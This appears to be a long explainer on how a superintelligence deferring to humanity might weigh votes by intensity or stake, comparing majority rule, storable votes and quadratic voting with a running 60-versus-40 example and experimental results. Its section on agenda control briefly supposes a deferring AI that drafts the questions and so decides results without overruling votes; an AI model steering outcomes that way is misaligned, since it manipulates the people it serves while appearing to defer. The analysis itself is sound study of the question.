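# Weighting votes by strength of preference or by stake when a superintelligence defers to humanity

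## How majority rule treats strong and weak preferences

Under majority rule, each person casts one vote, all votes count equally, and the option with more than half of the votes wins. A vote shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so a voter who mildly favors a proposal cancels out a voter whose life it would ruin.

This old complaint would matter more with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. One way to keep such a system answerable to people is deference, which means that on shared questions it acts on what people collectively choose and not on its own view of what is best. Researchers already study collective control of present-day AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences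 into one decision, to find points in an AI system's development where the public could have a say. The paper accepts that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' and proposes that people set those weights democratically too, but this would require an earlier vote, which would also need weights.

### Terms and a running example

Intensity and stake are two different grounds for giving one person more say than another. Intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Stake is how much a decision affects a person's interests. A toddler who lives below a failing dam has an enormous stake but no opinion, while an engineer on another continent may care passionately about the dam and lose nothing if it bursts.

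A count can reflect strength of preference or stake through voting weight, the number by which a person's vote is multiplied. A vote is pivotal if it changes the result, and a person's voting power is the chance that their vote will be pivotal. Power need not be proportional to weight. If three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and a proposal needs 51 to pass, any two of them can pass it, so the voter with weight 2 has as much power as each of the others.

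An ordinary ballot collects ordinal preferences, which only rank the options. Cardinal preferences also include the size of the gaps between options. Economists write cardinal preferences as utilities, numbers that represent how much a person prefers each outcome. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary for each person, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose 100 people vote on a permanent change to a place they all share. Sixty of them would gain 1 unit of utility each, and forty would lose 3 units each. The change passes by 60 votes to 40. The winners gain 60 units in total and the losers lose 120, so the group ends up 60 units worse off than without the change.

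Subtracting 120 from 60 relies on the contentious assumption that a unit of one person's utility equals a unit of another's. Nothing in the votes or in the definition of utility justifies that assumption. Equating the two is an interpersonal comparison of utility, and whether anyone can make such a comparison on good grounds is a hard question.

Part of the complaint against majority rule holds even without comparing the strength of different people's preferences. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), in *The Structure of the Models*, argued that a voting rule should be judged over a whole series of issues. In this case, wins and losses don't even out over such a series, though a defender of majority rule might hope they would. If everyone takes turns, spending 60% of decisions among the sixty who gain 1 unit and 40% among the forty who lose 3, each person averages 0.6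 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 units per decision, on their own scale. Everyone would do better if the group never made any of the changes.

Majority rule maximises the total when the two sides care roughly equally. If m people out of n gain g each on average and the rest lose l each, the majority's choice raises the total when l/g is less than m/(n − m). For a 60–40 split the break-even ratio is 1.5, so the majority's choice lowers the total in the example, where the forty care three times as much as the sixty. The ratio is 9 for a 90–10 split but about 1.04 for a 51–49 split, so in a close vote even a slight difference in intensity can make the majority's choice lower the total.

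*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, by Casella and Sanchez, gives some evidence of how often this happens. In 2016 they asked 647 Californians how they would vote on four propositions then in preparation for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on bonds. Each respondent also divided 100 points among the four by importance. They call a result efficient when the side with more points in total wins. They split the respondents into two samples, drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each, and scored majority voting on a scale where 0% is the expected result of a coin toss and 100% is the efficient result every time. Majority voting scored 71% in one set of simulations and 94% in the other. In the original samples, the side with fewer points won only once, on immigration, by 129 votes to 125.

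On the same scale the running example scores minus 100%, so it is an unusually bad case. The survey is also more favorable to majority rule than it might look, or at least less conclusive. It covered only four propositions, and by giving everybody a budget of 100 points it assumes, without measuring it, that everyone's preferences have the same total strength.

### The intensity problem

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the problem its standard form in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). As Casella and Sanchez restate it, people who care a great deal should be able to outvote a larger group that hardly cares, but only when the difference in feeling is real. Dahl saw no realistic way to arrange this, because nobody can easily observe intensities or decide which cases qualify. He also thought that the American devices that supposedly protect minorities, such as judicial review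 and equal representation of the states in the Senate, fail to protect them. The graduate students' reading notes archived as Wikisum's *Dahl* quote his conclusion: "No solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules."

Henry Mayo was less troubled. In 1960 he conceded that it would offend common sense and fair play for a bare, lukewarm majority to overrule a passionate minority. But he considered the case artificial and thought it would not arise except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities, though that is a large exception.

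Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, began with two couples choosing after dinner between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation. Three of them have mild preferences, but the fourth, Mr Smith, is exhausted, has heard chamber music all afternoon and badly wants to sit and talk. Some theorists, they wrote, find it easy to answer that Smith should have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

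Kendall and Carey cared about intensity because it affects cooperation. They denied that an intense preference should win merely because it is intense. They argued that a government that ignores intensity becomes unstable and loses help it needs for its own objectives, so a good political system lets each side correctly anticipate how the other will react. They also noticed that Dahl found majority rule intolerable in the lopsided case but appealed to the value of stability, without giving an ethical reason for departing from majority rule. Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, had already complained that Dahl left the ethical issues unexplored even though they seemed central.

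There were two reasons to heed a minority that cares a great deal: its losses may outweigh the majority's gains, and it can make trouble. The early debate relied heavily on the second, which is weaker if a superintelligence carries out the decision, because a minority would probably be less able to obstruct it.

### How intensity gets into ordinary politics

Elections are only one stage of politics, and people who care more have more effect at most of the others. Strength of preference also matters in elections, because voting takes time and people with little interest in a question have less reason to turn up. If 21 of the sixty stay at home while all forty vote, the change fails by 40 to 39. Hill argues in *Frustrated Majorities* that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority against a less intense majority, because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care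 intensely about an issue. Turnout only partly filters out weak preferences, however, since many people with no real interest in the issue vote from a sense of duty.

Vote trading is more precise. In *Simple Majority Voting*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that a passionate opponent of a measure and a lukewarm supporter could both gain if the opponent traded support on another matter for the supporter's vote. In the running example, the forty need eleven defectors. Each defector gives up 1 unit, so favours worth slightly more than 1 unit to each would be enough, and the forty have 120 units to lose. The rest of the sixty can make counter-offers, but their side has only 60 units at stake. Trading changes the result only when the minority has more at stake in total.

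Vote trading works best where a fairly small number of people vote openly on a continuing series of measures, as in a legislature. In a referendum with a secret ballot, nobody can check whether a partner kept the bargain. Trading can also lead to overspending, which Buchanan and Tullock illustrated with a township of 100 farmers who vote on repairs to local roads and share every bill. Each small group of farmers trades votes until it has a majority for repairing its own road. Because the farmers outside each bargain still pay their share, the township ends up with better and more expensive roads than the farmers along them would think worth the money.

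After the vote come lobbying, lawsuits, foot-dragging by officials, refusal to comply and riots. McMurray (2025), in *The Invisible Hand of Politics*, models the whole of this as a tug of war. Each of n citizens has an ideal policy on a line, and a citizen's loss is the square of the distance between that ideal and the actual policy. Pulling on the policy costs the square of the effort. The policy ends up at its starting point x₀ plus the sum of everyone's pulls. Each citizen's best choice is to pull with an effort equal to the remaining distance, so those who dislike the policy most pull hardest, and the policy settles at

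x* = (x₀ + n·x̄) / (n + 1),

where x̄ is the average of the ideal policies. With many citizens the starting point hardly matters, and the average is exactly the policy that minimises total losses.

The running example fits this model if the change can come in degrees, with 0 for leaving the place alone and 1 for the full change. The sixty have an ideal of 1, and the forty have an ideal of −1, an equally large change in the opposite direction. Moving from 0 to 1 then leaves each of the sixty 1 unit better off and each of the forty 3 units worse off, as before. The vote selects 1. The average ideal is 0.2, and the struggle after the vote moves the policy back to about 0.21, which is 64 units better in total than the full change.

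But the group loses 96 units in the struggle because opposing efforts mostly cancel out, so it would have done better to accept the bad decision. If effort is ten times harder, people make far less of it, and the loss from the struggle drops below 10 units while the policy still settles near 0.27. In this model, then, resistance does the most good when it is difficult but possible. McMurray also finds that policy tilts towards whoever can exert influence more easily, so the effects of money and connections can be mistaken for strong preferences.

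### When an AI carries out the majority's wish

Majority rule seems tolerable partly because majorities have always had to act through officials who stall, police who enforce unevenly and neighbours who may fight back. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg argues that these checks vanish when an AI can do what a bare majority wants without effort or risk. Cederborg examines alignment targets (the goals designers try to give an AI) that are drawn from the whole population, and warns that intuitions about familiar concepts tend to fail when people transfer them to AI.

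The argument holds up well for everything that happens after the vote. In the tug-of-war model, if citizens' efforts can no longer move the policy, it stays where the vote put it. In the example, that is at 1, with the full loss of 60 units compared with no change. Kendall and Carey's practical case for heeding an intense minority also fails, because it depended on the government's need for cooperation. McMurray notes that public sentiment affects policy even under authoritarian regimes, but a superintelligence that could do without officials, soldiers and taxpayers would have no practical need to heed it.

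The choice of ballot can weaken the checks that operate before and during the vote. A secret referendum prevents most vote trading, even with no AI involved, and issue-by-issue voting removes the candidates who would have courted a minority with strong preferences. A different ballot could restore some of these checks.

Cederborg's argument also assumes that the majority stays together, which Buchanan and Tullock gave a reason to doubt. If 51 of their farmers combine to exploit the other 49, the 49 only need to win over two of them by promising excellent roads, and the new majority is as easy to break as the old one. This is a serious objection for a series of decisions about who gets what. It is much weaker for a permanent change that a superintelligence carries out the day after the vote, because there is no later round in which the coalition can fall apart. It also fails if the minority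 has nothing to offer that the majority couldn't get from the AI anyway.

According to Wikisum, Dahl credited the survival of minorities more to shared values than to constitutions. Most citizens agree on the basics, and this agreement narrows the options that political disputes are about. This check would remain even with an obedient AI, because a majority that doesn't want to do something terrible won't ask for it. But Dahl was describing one country, and humanity as a whole agrees on less. Shared values also protect minorities better from cruelty than from inattention. In the running example, the sixty may wish the forty no harm and simply not know that the forty stand to lose three times as much. Kendall and Carey thought it was too much to expect ordinary voters to foresee even how their choices would affect other people's willingness to cooperate.

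A commenter on Cederborg's post objected that nobody is likely to build a population-following AI first, because an instruction-following AI is easier to make and its builders would rather it serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg replied that an instruction-following AI could be a step towards a population-following one, which a coalition of governments might later build. People could not just ask the first AI how to combine everyone's wishes, because they disagree about how to handle disagreement, and any answer would presuppose some method. The reply is a good reason to study population-following AIs now, but it does little to show that anyone will build one.

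If someone does, any protection for people who care intensely must come mostly from voters' restraint or from the design of the ballot. A better ballot might improve on ordinary politics by reaching something like the 0.2 compromise without the 96 units of wasted effort. Storable votes, quadratic voting and a say in proportion to stake are three attempts at such a ballot.

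## Storable votes: a fixed stock spread over many decisions

In a storable votes system, each voter has a fixed stock of votes to spread over several decisions. Each decision is between two options, and the option with more votes wins. The economist Alessandra Casella designed the system in *Storable votes* (2005) for committees that meet regularly, such as the council of the European Central Bank, which repeatedly decides whether to change interest rates. In her original version, members receive one new vote at each meeting and may save it for later. In other versions, they hold the whole stock from the start, or have one regular vote on every decision and a few bonus votes to add wherever they like. A vote cast on one decision can't be used on another, so people have a reason to save votes for the decisions that matter most to them.

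### Why a voter spends more where more is at issue

Casella's simplest case has two voters and two meetings. Each voter is equally likely to want either option, and a coin toss settles ties. A voter with more votes than the other always wins. A voter with the same number succeeds three times in four, because the two agree half the time and the voter wins half of the disagreements. A voter with fewer votes succeeds only when the two agree, which is half the time. So one extra vote adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, whether the voter goes from fewer votes to the same number or from the same number to more.

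Let v be the voter's intensity at the first meeting and v̄ the average intensity they expect at the second. Casting a vote now is worth v/4 and saving it is worth v̄/4, so the voter should cast it now if

v > v̄.

If intensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the voter should cast the vote when v is above 0.5, whatever the other voter does.

The calculation gets much harder with more voters or meetings, because the value of a vote depends on how many votes everyone else has left. But Casella proved that the best number of votes to cast never falls as a voter's preference gets stronger. An extra vote can't reduce the chance of winning, so if two votes are worth casting for a mild preference, they are worth casting for a strong one in the same situation.

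Casella also proved that, for two voters, storable votes give each a higher expected utility than majority voting, and that the advantage grows with the number of meetings. But with two meetings and evenly spread intensities of preference, groups of three and five do slightly worse than under majority voting. This is because everyone casts all their remaining votes at the last meeting, however little they care about the decision. In a group of three, a member who has saved a vote can cast two votes, tie with the other two members, and may win the coin toss over something trivial. Her analysis suggests that storable votes again outperform majority voting in larger groups, over longer series of decisions, or where extreme preferences are rare.

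### Sixty against forty

Suppose the 100 people of the running example vote on the same day on the permanent change and on a new road, with two votes each. The sixty want both, and each would gain 1 unit from either. The forty want neither, and each would lose 3 units from the change but only 1 from the road. Two separate majority votes would pass both proposals. The group would lose 60 units on the change and gain 20 on the road, a net loss of 40.

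With storable votes, the sixty have no reason to favor one proposal over the other, so each puts one vote on each. The forty put both their votes on the change and defeat it 80 to 60. The road passes 60 to 0, and the group ends up 20 units better off. If the sixty cared more about the change than the road and also put both their votes on it, the change would pass 120 to 80.

The forty could not have got this result by trading votes. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman point out in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2005) that a majority that agrees on everything already wins everything, so its members have nothing to gain from a trade. Storable votes also require no partner or promises, and they work in a secret ballot.

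The forty's victory depends on the sixty failing to react. If the sixty put 81 votes on the change and 39 on the road, and the forty stick to their plan, the sixty win both, by 81 to 80 and 39 to 0. The forty could then switch to the road and win it by 80 to 39. The sixty have only 120 votes, so they can't put more than 80 on both proposals, and the forty can always win one if they correctly guess which has fewer of the sixty's votes. A minority that obviously cares about only one proposal loses this advantage, because the majority can predict where its votes will go. A large crowd voting in secret would find it hard to arrange an 81 to 39 split, but a disciplined party could probably manage it.

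When there are more decisions, a smaller minority can win one of them. With ten decisions and ten votes each, 10 people can put 100 votes on a single decision and beat 90 people who spread their votes evenly. Requiring people to cast a regular vote on every decision makes it harder for a minority to win. Suppose everyone must cast one regular vote on each of two decisions and has two bonus votes to add. A majority of 60 can then put 120 votes on each decision, and a minority of 40 can put at most 120 on either. Casella and colleagues show that in this version a united majority of M can guarantee winning both decisions against a united minority of m whenever 2M is greater than 3m. A split of 60 to 40 is exactly on the border, and at 61 to 39 the minority loses both decisions if the majority splits its bonus votes evenly.

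### What the votes reveal

A voter who puts both votes on the change shows that it matters more to them than the road does, but not whether it matters more to them than to anyone else. If all the forty's losses were a tenth as large, each of them would lose 0.3 units from the change and 0.1 from the road. They would vote as before and still defeat the change by 80 to 60, but the group would forgo a gain of 60 units to spare the forty a total loss of 12. The ballots would also be the same if the losses were ten times as large, so a person who cares desperately about everything has the same influence as a person who cares slightly about everything.

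Casella and colleagues accept this. They treat intensity as a comparison between issues for a single voter, measured against that voter's own average over all the decisions that might come to a vote. They also assume that everyone's intensities follow the same distribution. If one group's intensities ran up to 2 and the other's only up to 1, they ask, what could justify treating the first group as caring twice as much on average? It is a fair question, but every gain in total welfare they report depends on the assumption that people care equally overall.

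### Laboratory experiments

The best strategy in a storable votes game is often too hard to work out, so it was unclear whether real voters would benefit from the system. Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested it on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. A computer gave each student a value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and the experimenters paid students according to the values of the votes that went their way. Each student had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals.

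Most students did not find the theoretically best strategy, but they did cast more votes when a decision was worth more to them. In every two-proposal session, more than half of them broke that pattern in fewer than 10% of rounds. This was enough to bring payoffs very close to the theoretical prediction, which accounted for 97.5% of the variation between sessions. On a scale where 0% means deciding at random whenever the group disagreed and 100% means making the best possible decisions, storable votes beat majority voting by an average of 38 points in groups of two and 4 points in groups of six, and trailed it by 3 points in groups of three. Majority voting is a weak comparison for groups of two, because it can only settle their disagreements by coin toss.

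Those students could be on either side of any proposal. The experiments in *Minorities and Storable Votes* are closer to the sixty and the forty. Most committees had three members who opposed every proposal and two who supported every one, so the two would never have won under majority voting. Each committee voted on two proposals, and each member had two bonus votes. When members on the same side always had the same intensity, the minority won 20% to 25% of the decisions. When each member's intensity was independent of the others', it won only about 15%, because the two minority members often cared most about different proposals.

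Storable votes had a mixed effect on the group's total gains. With shared intensities, they raised the share of possible gains the group achieved by about 2 percentage points over majority voting, compared with a predicted 7. With independent intensities, they lowered it by almost 10 points, compared with a predicted loss of 4. Letting each side coordinate by chat, or giving one person control of all the side's votes, did not bring the total up to the prediction. On grounds of fairness, letting a minority win more often may well be worth some loss in the total.

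The difference between shared and independent intensities would matter even more in a vote of all humanity. If millions of people on each side have independent intensities drawn from the same distribution, the two sides' average intensities will be almost equal. The larger side will then nearly always have more at stake in total, so there is no reason to let the minority win for the sake of the total. If a decision affects everyone on a side in the same way, so that they feel alike, the averages can differ however many people vote. Casella and colleagues calculate that with shared intensities, two decisions and a very large, almost evenly divided electorate, storable votes would achieve three-eighths of the possible improvement on a coin toss, and majority voting practically none.

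### A bonus vote in student elections

*Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (2010) reports a survey that Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues attached to the ballots for student elections at two schools of Columbia University in 2006. Voters rated the importance of each two-sided contest from 1 to 10 and named the one on which they would have used a single bonus vote. The bonus vote was hypothetical because the organisers would not allow a change to the real count. The survey received 276 usable replies from the School of General Studies, which had three such contests, and 502 from Columbia College, which had four.

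The bonus vote would not have changed any result. The contest for academic affairs representative at the College shows why. Among the respondents, 230 supported one candidate and rated the contest 4.9 on average, while the other candidate's 195 supporters rated it 6.1, which gave the minority a slightly higher total score. But only 38 of the 195 would have cast their bonus vote there, against 30 of the 230, so the majority would still have won by 260 to 233. Most students on both sides wanted to use their bonus vote on the executive board, the most prominent contest. At General Studies, 208 of the 276 would have used theirs in the election for president.

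To simulate slightly different electorates, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the replies at each school and tried four rules for how people would use the bonus vote. The minority won at least one contest in 14% to 16% of the samples at General Studies and in 11% to 29% at the College. The researchers also rescaled each student's ratings to the same sum and totaled the scores of the winning sides. When the minority won at the College, this total rose in at least 86% of cases. At General Studies, where supporters of the rival candidates cared about equally, it rose in at most 72% of cases, and under one of the four rules the average effect was slightly negative. Casella and Sanchez later applied a similar method to their California survey, for both storable votes and quadratic voting.

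The survey is weak evidence of how people would use real bonus votes, because these were low-stakes elections and the students gave up nothing by answering. It is better evidence that the two sides' priorities often coincide. In the underlying theory, if the sides differ in numbers but not in intensity, everybody casts the bonus vote in the contest they expect to be closest, and the results are the same as under majority rule, which does well in that case anyway. The harder case is a minority that cares more than the majority about a question that is also the majority's top priority. Its members can cast all their votes on that question and still lose, as the forty do by 120 to 80.

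### Who controls the agenda

When people can save votes, the order of the decisions becomes important. In her first paper, Casella raised the concern that whoever controls the agenda might get opponents to use up their votes before the decision that matters. She tested part of this concern in *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011). Groups of three or four students at New York University voted on three proposals, and each student had one bonus vote. In some sessions a computer set the order of the proposals, and in others a group member acting as chair chose it.

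In theory a chair can profit from this indirectly. For example, if the other members know that the chair always puts their own top priority first, they will expect the chair to use the bonus vote there and will tend to use theirs elsewhere. Casella calculated that a chair who managed this would do about 2% better than the other members in a group of three and about 1% better in a group of four. In the experiment the other members did not seem to realise that the order could be a signal, and the chair's advantage or disadvantage was always below 1%. About 70% of the students put the bonus vote on their own top priority more than nine times in ten. Total payoffs again came close to the theory, roughly equalling those of majority voting in groups of three and clearly exceeding them in groups of four.

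The chairs in this experiment had very little power, because all three proposals were fixed and all voters knew their own values for them before voting began. Casella left control over the content of the agenda for later work, though she suspected it might not matter much more than the power these chairs had, since voters are uncertain about future proposals whoever chooses them. That seems too hopeful. In the running example, a chair who merged the change and the road into one proposal would leave the forty with nothing to trade off, and the package would pass by 120 to 80. A chair could also open with a proposal that the forty dread even more than the change, let them spend their votes defeating it, and then bring up the change. If a superintelligence that defers to people also drafts the questions, it could decide many results this way without overruling any votes.

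### Linking a large number of decisions

Storable votes are a simple case of a more general method. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that people can reveal their intensities almost perfectly if a group links enough similar decisions together. In their first example, two people repeatedly choose between a and b. For each choice, a person's preference is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, where the sign shows which option they prefer and the size shows how strongly. The aim is to choose the option with the larger total strength of preference. With only one decision this fails, because everyone with a preference of size 1 would claim size 2.

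If K decisions are linked and each person must report each of the four values on exactly a quarter of them, exaggerating on one decision means understating on another. Someone who reports a 2 where their true value is 1, and a 1 where it is 2, improves their chance of winning where they gain 1 and reduces it where they gain 2, so they don't benefit from the swap. People will still have to misreport a little, because their real preferences won't divide into exact quarters. The share of these forced errors shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so going from 100 linked decisions to 10,000 would cut it to about a tenth.

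Jackson and Sonnenschein proved this for any number of people and any efficient target rule, meaning one where no other rule would raise someone's expected utility without lowering someone else's. With some safeguards added, even a coalition that coordinates its reports gains almost nothing when K is large. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel later found, in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (2022), that one definition in the paper was too strict, but the theorem holds with a looser one. The method itself doesn't require comparing utility between people, but choosing a target rule can, since many rules are efficient and they favor different people. The rule in the example adds the two people's numbers together as if their units were equal.

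The assumptions are demanding. To set the quotas, the designer must know how often each person has each preference. Preferences must be independent between people and from one decision to the next, and a person's total utility must be the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions. All the decisions must also be copies of the same basic problem. Real political questions violate most of these assumptions. People who lose their homes to one decision may need different things from the next, and neighbours tend to want the same things. A quota can also be unfair. If it allowed strong preferences on only a quarter of the decisions, someone for whom half the decisions are disastrous would have to report some of the disasters as minor.

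More recent work suggests that knowing the overall pattern is essential. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a person delegates several decisions to a better-informed agent with different interests. If the person knows nothing about how the circumstances of the decisions vary together, linking the decisions gives them no benefit in the worst case. A superintelligence could probably estimate such patterns far better than a human committee, but it could not make related decisions independent.

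### One irreversible question

If a superintelligence puts only the permanent change to a vote, everyone spends their whole stock on it, and storable votes reduce to majority rule, as Casella notes for any series with a single decision. The change passes by 120 to 80 with two votes each, and by 60,000 to 40,000 with a thousand votes each. Either way, the group is 60 units worse off.

The superintelligence could instead put the change on a ballot with nine ordinary decisions and give everyone ten votes. The forty could cast 400 votes against the change, and the sixty would need more than 400 of their 600 to pass it. If the sixty cared more about several of the ordinary decisions, many of them would save their votes for those, and the change would fail. This is the best case for storable votes, but it depends on the majority having other priorities. Many people on both sides are likely to rank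 a permanent change to a shared place near the top of their lists. The forty's priority would also be easy to guess. If the sixty knew that the forty would cast all their votes against the change, they could cast 401 for it and still win the other nine decisions with their remaining 199.

Timing also matters if people vote on the questions one after another, as in Casella's original design. If the change comes up late and without warning, the forty may have spent their votes on things that seemed important at the time, and if it comes up early, people must guess what later votes will be worth. Under storable votes, the losers are usually compensated by the winners having fewer votes left for the next decisions, but this helps little if the change determines how everyone lives from then on. If the change also ended collective voting, saved votes would be worthless, so everyone would cast all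 their votes on it and the larger side would win.

Repetition is a further danger because the change can't be undone once it passes. If the forty spend their 400 votes to defeat it, the sixty can propose it again and pass it while the forty have no votes left. A rule against asking the same question twice would help, but someone would have to decide when a reworded proposal is still the same question.

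## Quadratic voting: a rising price for each extra vote

In quadratic voting, casting v votes on a question costs v squared. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so each extra vote costs more than the last. People can buy fractions of a vote, and the side with more votes wins. In the original version, voters pay with money, and the organisers refund the proceeds to everyone in roughly equal shares. In a later version, each voter gets an equal budget of voice credits, which they can spend only on votes and cannot transfer.

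The choice between money and credits matters a great deal when people vote on a single irreversible question. Storable votes then reduce to majority rule, because voters have no other use for them. Money has other uses, so the amount people pay for votes still indicates something about how strongly they feel. But using money also gives richer people more say.

*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) traces the idea to the economists Groves and Ledyard, who proposed quadratic prices for deciding how much of a public good to provide. Weyl later proposed using them for choices between two options, and Goeree and Zhang independently suggested a similar system.

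### How many votes a person buys

Suppose a voter would pay up to u dollars to get their way and thinks each vote has chance p of deciding the result. Casting v votes brings an expected gain of p·u·v and costs v², so the voter should choose the v that maximises

p·u·v − v².

Buying slightly more adds to the gain at the rate p·u and to the cost at the rate 2v. The voter should keep buying until the two rates are equal, which gives

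v = p·u/2.

If everyone has the same p, each person casts votes in proportion to what the result is worth to them. The side with more votes is then the side with more at stake in total, even though each voter has thought only about their own gain.

In the running example, suppose for now that a unit of utility is worth a dollar to everyone, and that p is 0.2. Each of the sixty casts 0.1 votes and pays 1 cent. Each of the forty casts 0.3 votes and pays 9 cents. The change fails by 12 votes to 6. This two-to-one ratio matches the utility at stake, since the forty would lose 120 units and the sixty would gain 60. A different p would change the number of votes but not the ratio. The voters pay $4.20 altogether, and each gets back about 4 cents, far too little to compensate the sixty for the dollar each hoped to gain.

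If the forty lost a tenth as much, they would cast only 1.2 votes in total and the change would pass by 6 to 1.2. Storable votes can't distinguish between these two cases.

### Why the price is the square

For any price c(v), a voter buys votes until the marginal cost equals p·u. Votes are therefore proportional to u only if the marginal cost is proportional to the number of votes already bought. Lalley and Weyl point out that only a quadratic price has this property.

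Other pricing rules distort the result. If v votes cost v to the power a, with a above 1, a person's votes are proportional to u to the power 1/(a − 1). Suppose v votes cost v³, and each of the forty would lose 2 units instead of 3. The change should still fail, because the total loss of 80 units exceeds the total gain of 60. But under the cubic price, votes grow only with the square root of u, so each of the forty casts about 1.41 times as many votes as each of the sixty. The change therefore passes by a ratio of about 60 to 57.

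A price that rises too slowly gives strong preferences too much weight. If v votes cost v to the power 1.5, the number of votes a person buys grows with the square of u. Suppose each of the forty would lose 1.3 units. The change should pass, because the sixty would gain 60 units in total and the forty would lose 52. But each of the forty casts 1.69 times as many votes as each of the sixty, so the change is defeated by 68 votes to 60.

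If the price of each extra vote rises very steeply, everyone casts nearly the same number of votes, as under one person, one vote. If the price stays flat, the few people who care most, or have the most money, can buy the result.

### The efficiency theorem

The derivation takes p as given, but p depends on how many votes everyone else buys. Lalley and Weyl worked out what happens when all voters take this into account. In their model, N voters choose between two options. Each voter's value for the result is an independent draw from the same distribution. Voters know their own value and the distribution, but not each other's values. The distribution has a finite minimum and maximum, and every value between them is possible. Near a tie, the result shifts gradually from one option to the other.

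They measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the option with the larger total value always wins, to 1, where it always loses. A coin toss scores one half. They prove that expected inefficiency tends to zero as N grows, in any equilibrium where voters with the same value behave alike. An equilibrium is a pattern of vote buying in which no voter would gain by changing only their own purchase.

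The theorem doesn't establish how fast this happens. When the average value is zero, so that the two sides are evenly matched, Lalley and Weyl conjecture that inefficiency with N voters is about s²/(16N), where s is the skewness of the distribution, a measure of how lopsided its tails are. With a skewness of 1 and a thousand voters, this is about 0.00006. People in this case buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values, but they buy very few. In an electorate of a million where values have a standard deviation of $1, a person with $1 at stake casts about 0.014 votes and pays a fiftieth of a cent.

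The equilibrium is odder when one side clearly has more at stake. That side is almost certain to win, so its members have little reason to buy votes, but if they bought too few, a single determined opponent could cheaply overturn the result. Most other people buy votes only because such an opponent might exist. When the range around a tie is narrow enough, the stronger side's total settles at a level that hardly depends on the number of voters, N, and is just high enough to deter all but the most extreme opponents. The chance that the electorate contains one of these extremists, who would reverse the result alone, is of order 1/N, so doubling N roughly halves it.

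For an electorate the size of humanity, a chance of order 1/N is negligible. The theorem's assumptions are a bigger worry. It assumes a fixed maximum on values, which obscures the possibility that a real population includes somebody willing to pay vastly more than everyone else. Real voters are also unlikely to work out that they should buy a billionth of a vote. The theorem also requires that people don't collude and that each person has only one account, a requirement that *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) stresses.

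### When people disagree about their chances

Goodman and Porter (2020), in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, challenge the assumption that everyone has the same p. Suppose supporters of a spending project think each vote has a one in a million chance of being pivotal, while opponents think it has a two in a million chance. The opponents then buy twice as many votes per dollar at stake, and they defeat any project whose benefits are less than twice its cost. In the running example, the sixty would win if they thought each vote was more than twice as likely to be pivotal as the forty did. An organised campaign might cause this by convincing its supporters that the vote is close.

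Goodman and Porter estimate that when a society chooses how much to spend this way, a twofold difference in p wastes 50 cents for every dollar spent. They approximate the loss as a triangle on a graph of supply and demand. The exact area under the demand curve they assume gives about 39 cents, which is still a lot. They also say that small differences can be very costly, but their formula doesn't support that if "small" means small in proportion, since it implies that a 10% difference wastes only half a cent per dollar.

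Their second objection is that the cost of taking part can change the result. Imagine 200 people who would each lose $1.01 from a proposal and one person who would gain $100. Everyone thinks p is 1/25. If voting takes no time or trouble, the 200 cast 4.04 votes in total, the one casts 2, and the proposal rightly fails. If taking part costs each voter $1, the 200 hardly vote and the proposal passes. Goodman and Porter argue that under one person, one vote the 200 would still turn out, because $1.01 is more than $1.

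This comparison is unfair to quadratic voting. Under one person, one vote, each voter has only a 1/25 chance of preventing the $1.01 loss, so the expected benefit of voting is about 4 cents and the 200 would stay at home under that system too. Quadratic voting still gives people with small stakes very little reason to take part. Even if they paid only for the votes themselves, buying the best number of votes would leave each of the 200 about 0.04 cents better off.

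A superintelligence could weaken both objections by making voting almost effortless and giving everyone the same estimate of p. But people would have to believe the estimate, and a confident forecast of a landslide would leave them little reason to buy votes.

Goodman and Porter also point out that money can buy persuasion as well as votes. Since each extra vote costs more, someone with a lot at stake soon does better by paying for advertising that persuades like-minded people to buy their first, cheap votes. They conclude that quadratic voting would make policy worse where concentrated interests already have too much influence, as with industries that depend on government favours, and could improve it where they have too little, as with gay rights. Their conclusion is reasonable when votes are bought with money. Voice credits can't pay for advertising, but voters who use them can still disagree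 about p.

### Paying with money

A person's willingness to pay depends on how much they care about the result and how much they would miss the money. The example has so far left out the second factor by assuming that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If u is now the utility a person gets from the result and b is the utility they get from one more dollar, they would pay up to u/b dollars for the result, and their votes are proportional to u/b.

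Suppose the forty are poorer than the sixty, and a dollar matters three times as much to each of them. Each of the forty would lose 3 units from the change but would pay only the same amount to stop it as each of the sixty would pay to pass it. The change passes 60 to 40, as it would under majority rule. Quadratic voting gives the right answer here only if a dollar matters less than twice as much to the forty as to the sixty.

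Differences in wealth don't change which option wins if rich and poor people have the same spread of preferences. Within each group, the side with more at stake casts more votes, and since the groups have the same preferences, they favour the same option. Wealth can change the outcome when rich and poor people want different things. Suppose 60 poor people would each gain t units of welfare from a measure, 40 rich people would each lose 1 unit, and a dollar matters twice as much to the poor. The measure raises total welfare if t is above 0.67, but it passes under quadratic voting only if t is above 1.33. Majority rule always passes it. So quadratic voting does better than majority rule when t is below 0.67, worse when t is between 0.67 and 1.33, and equally well above that.

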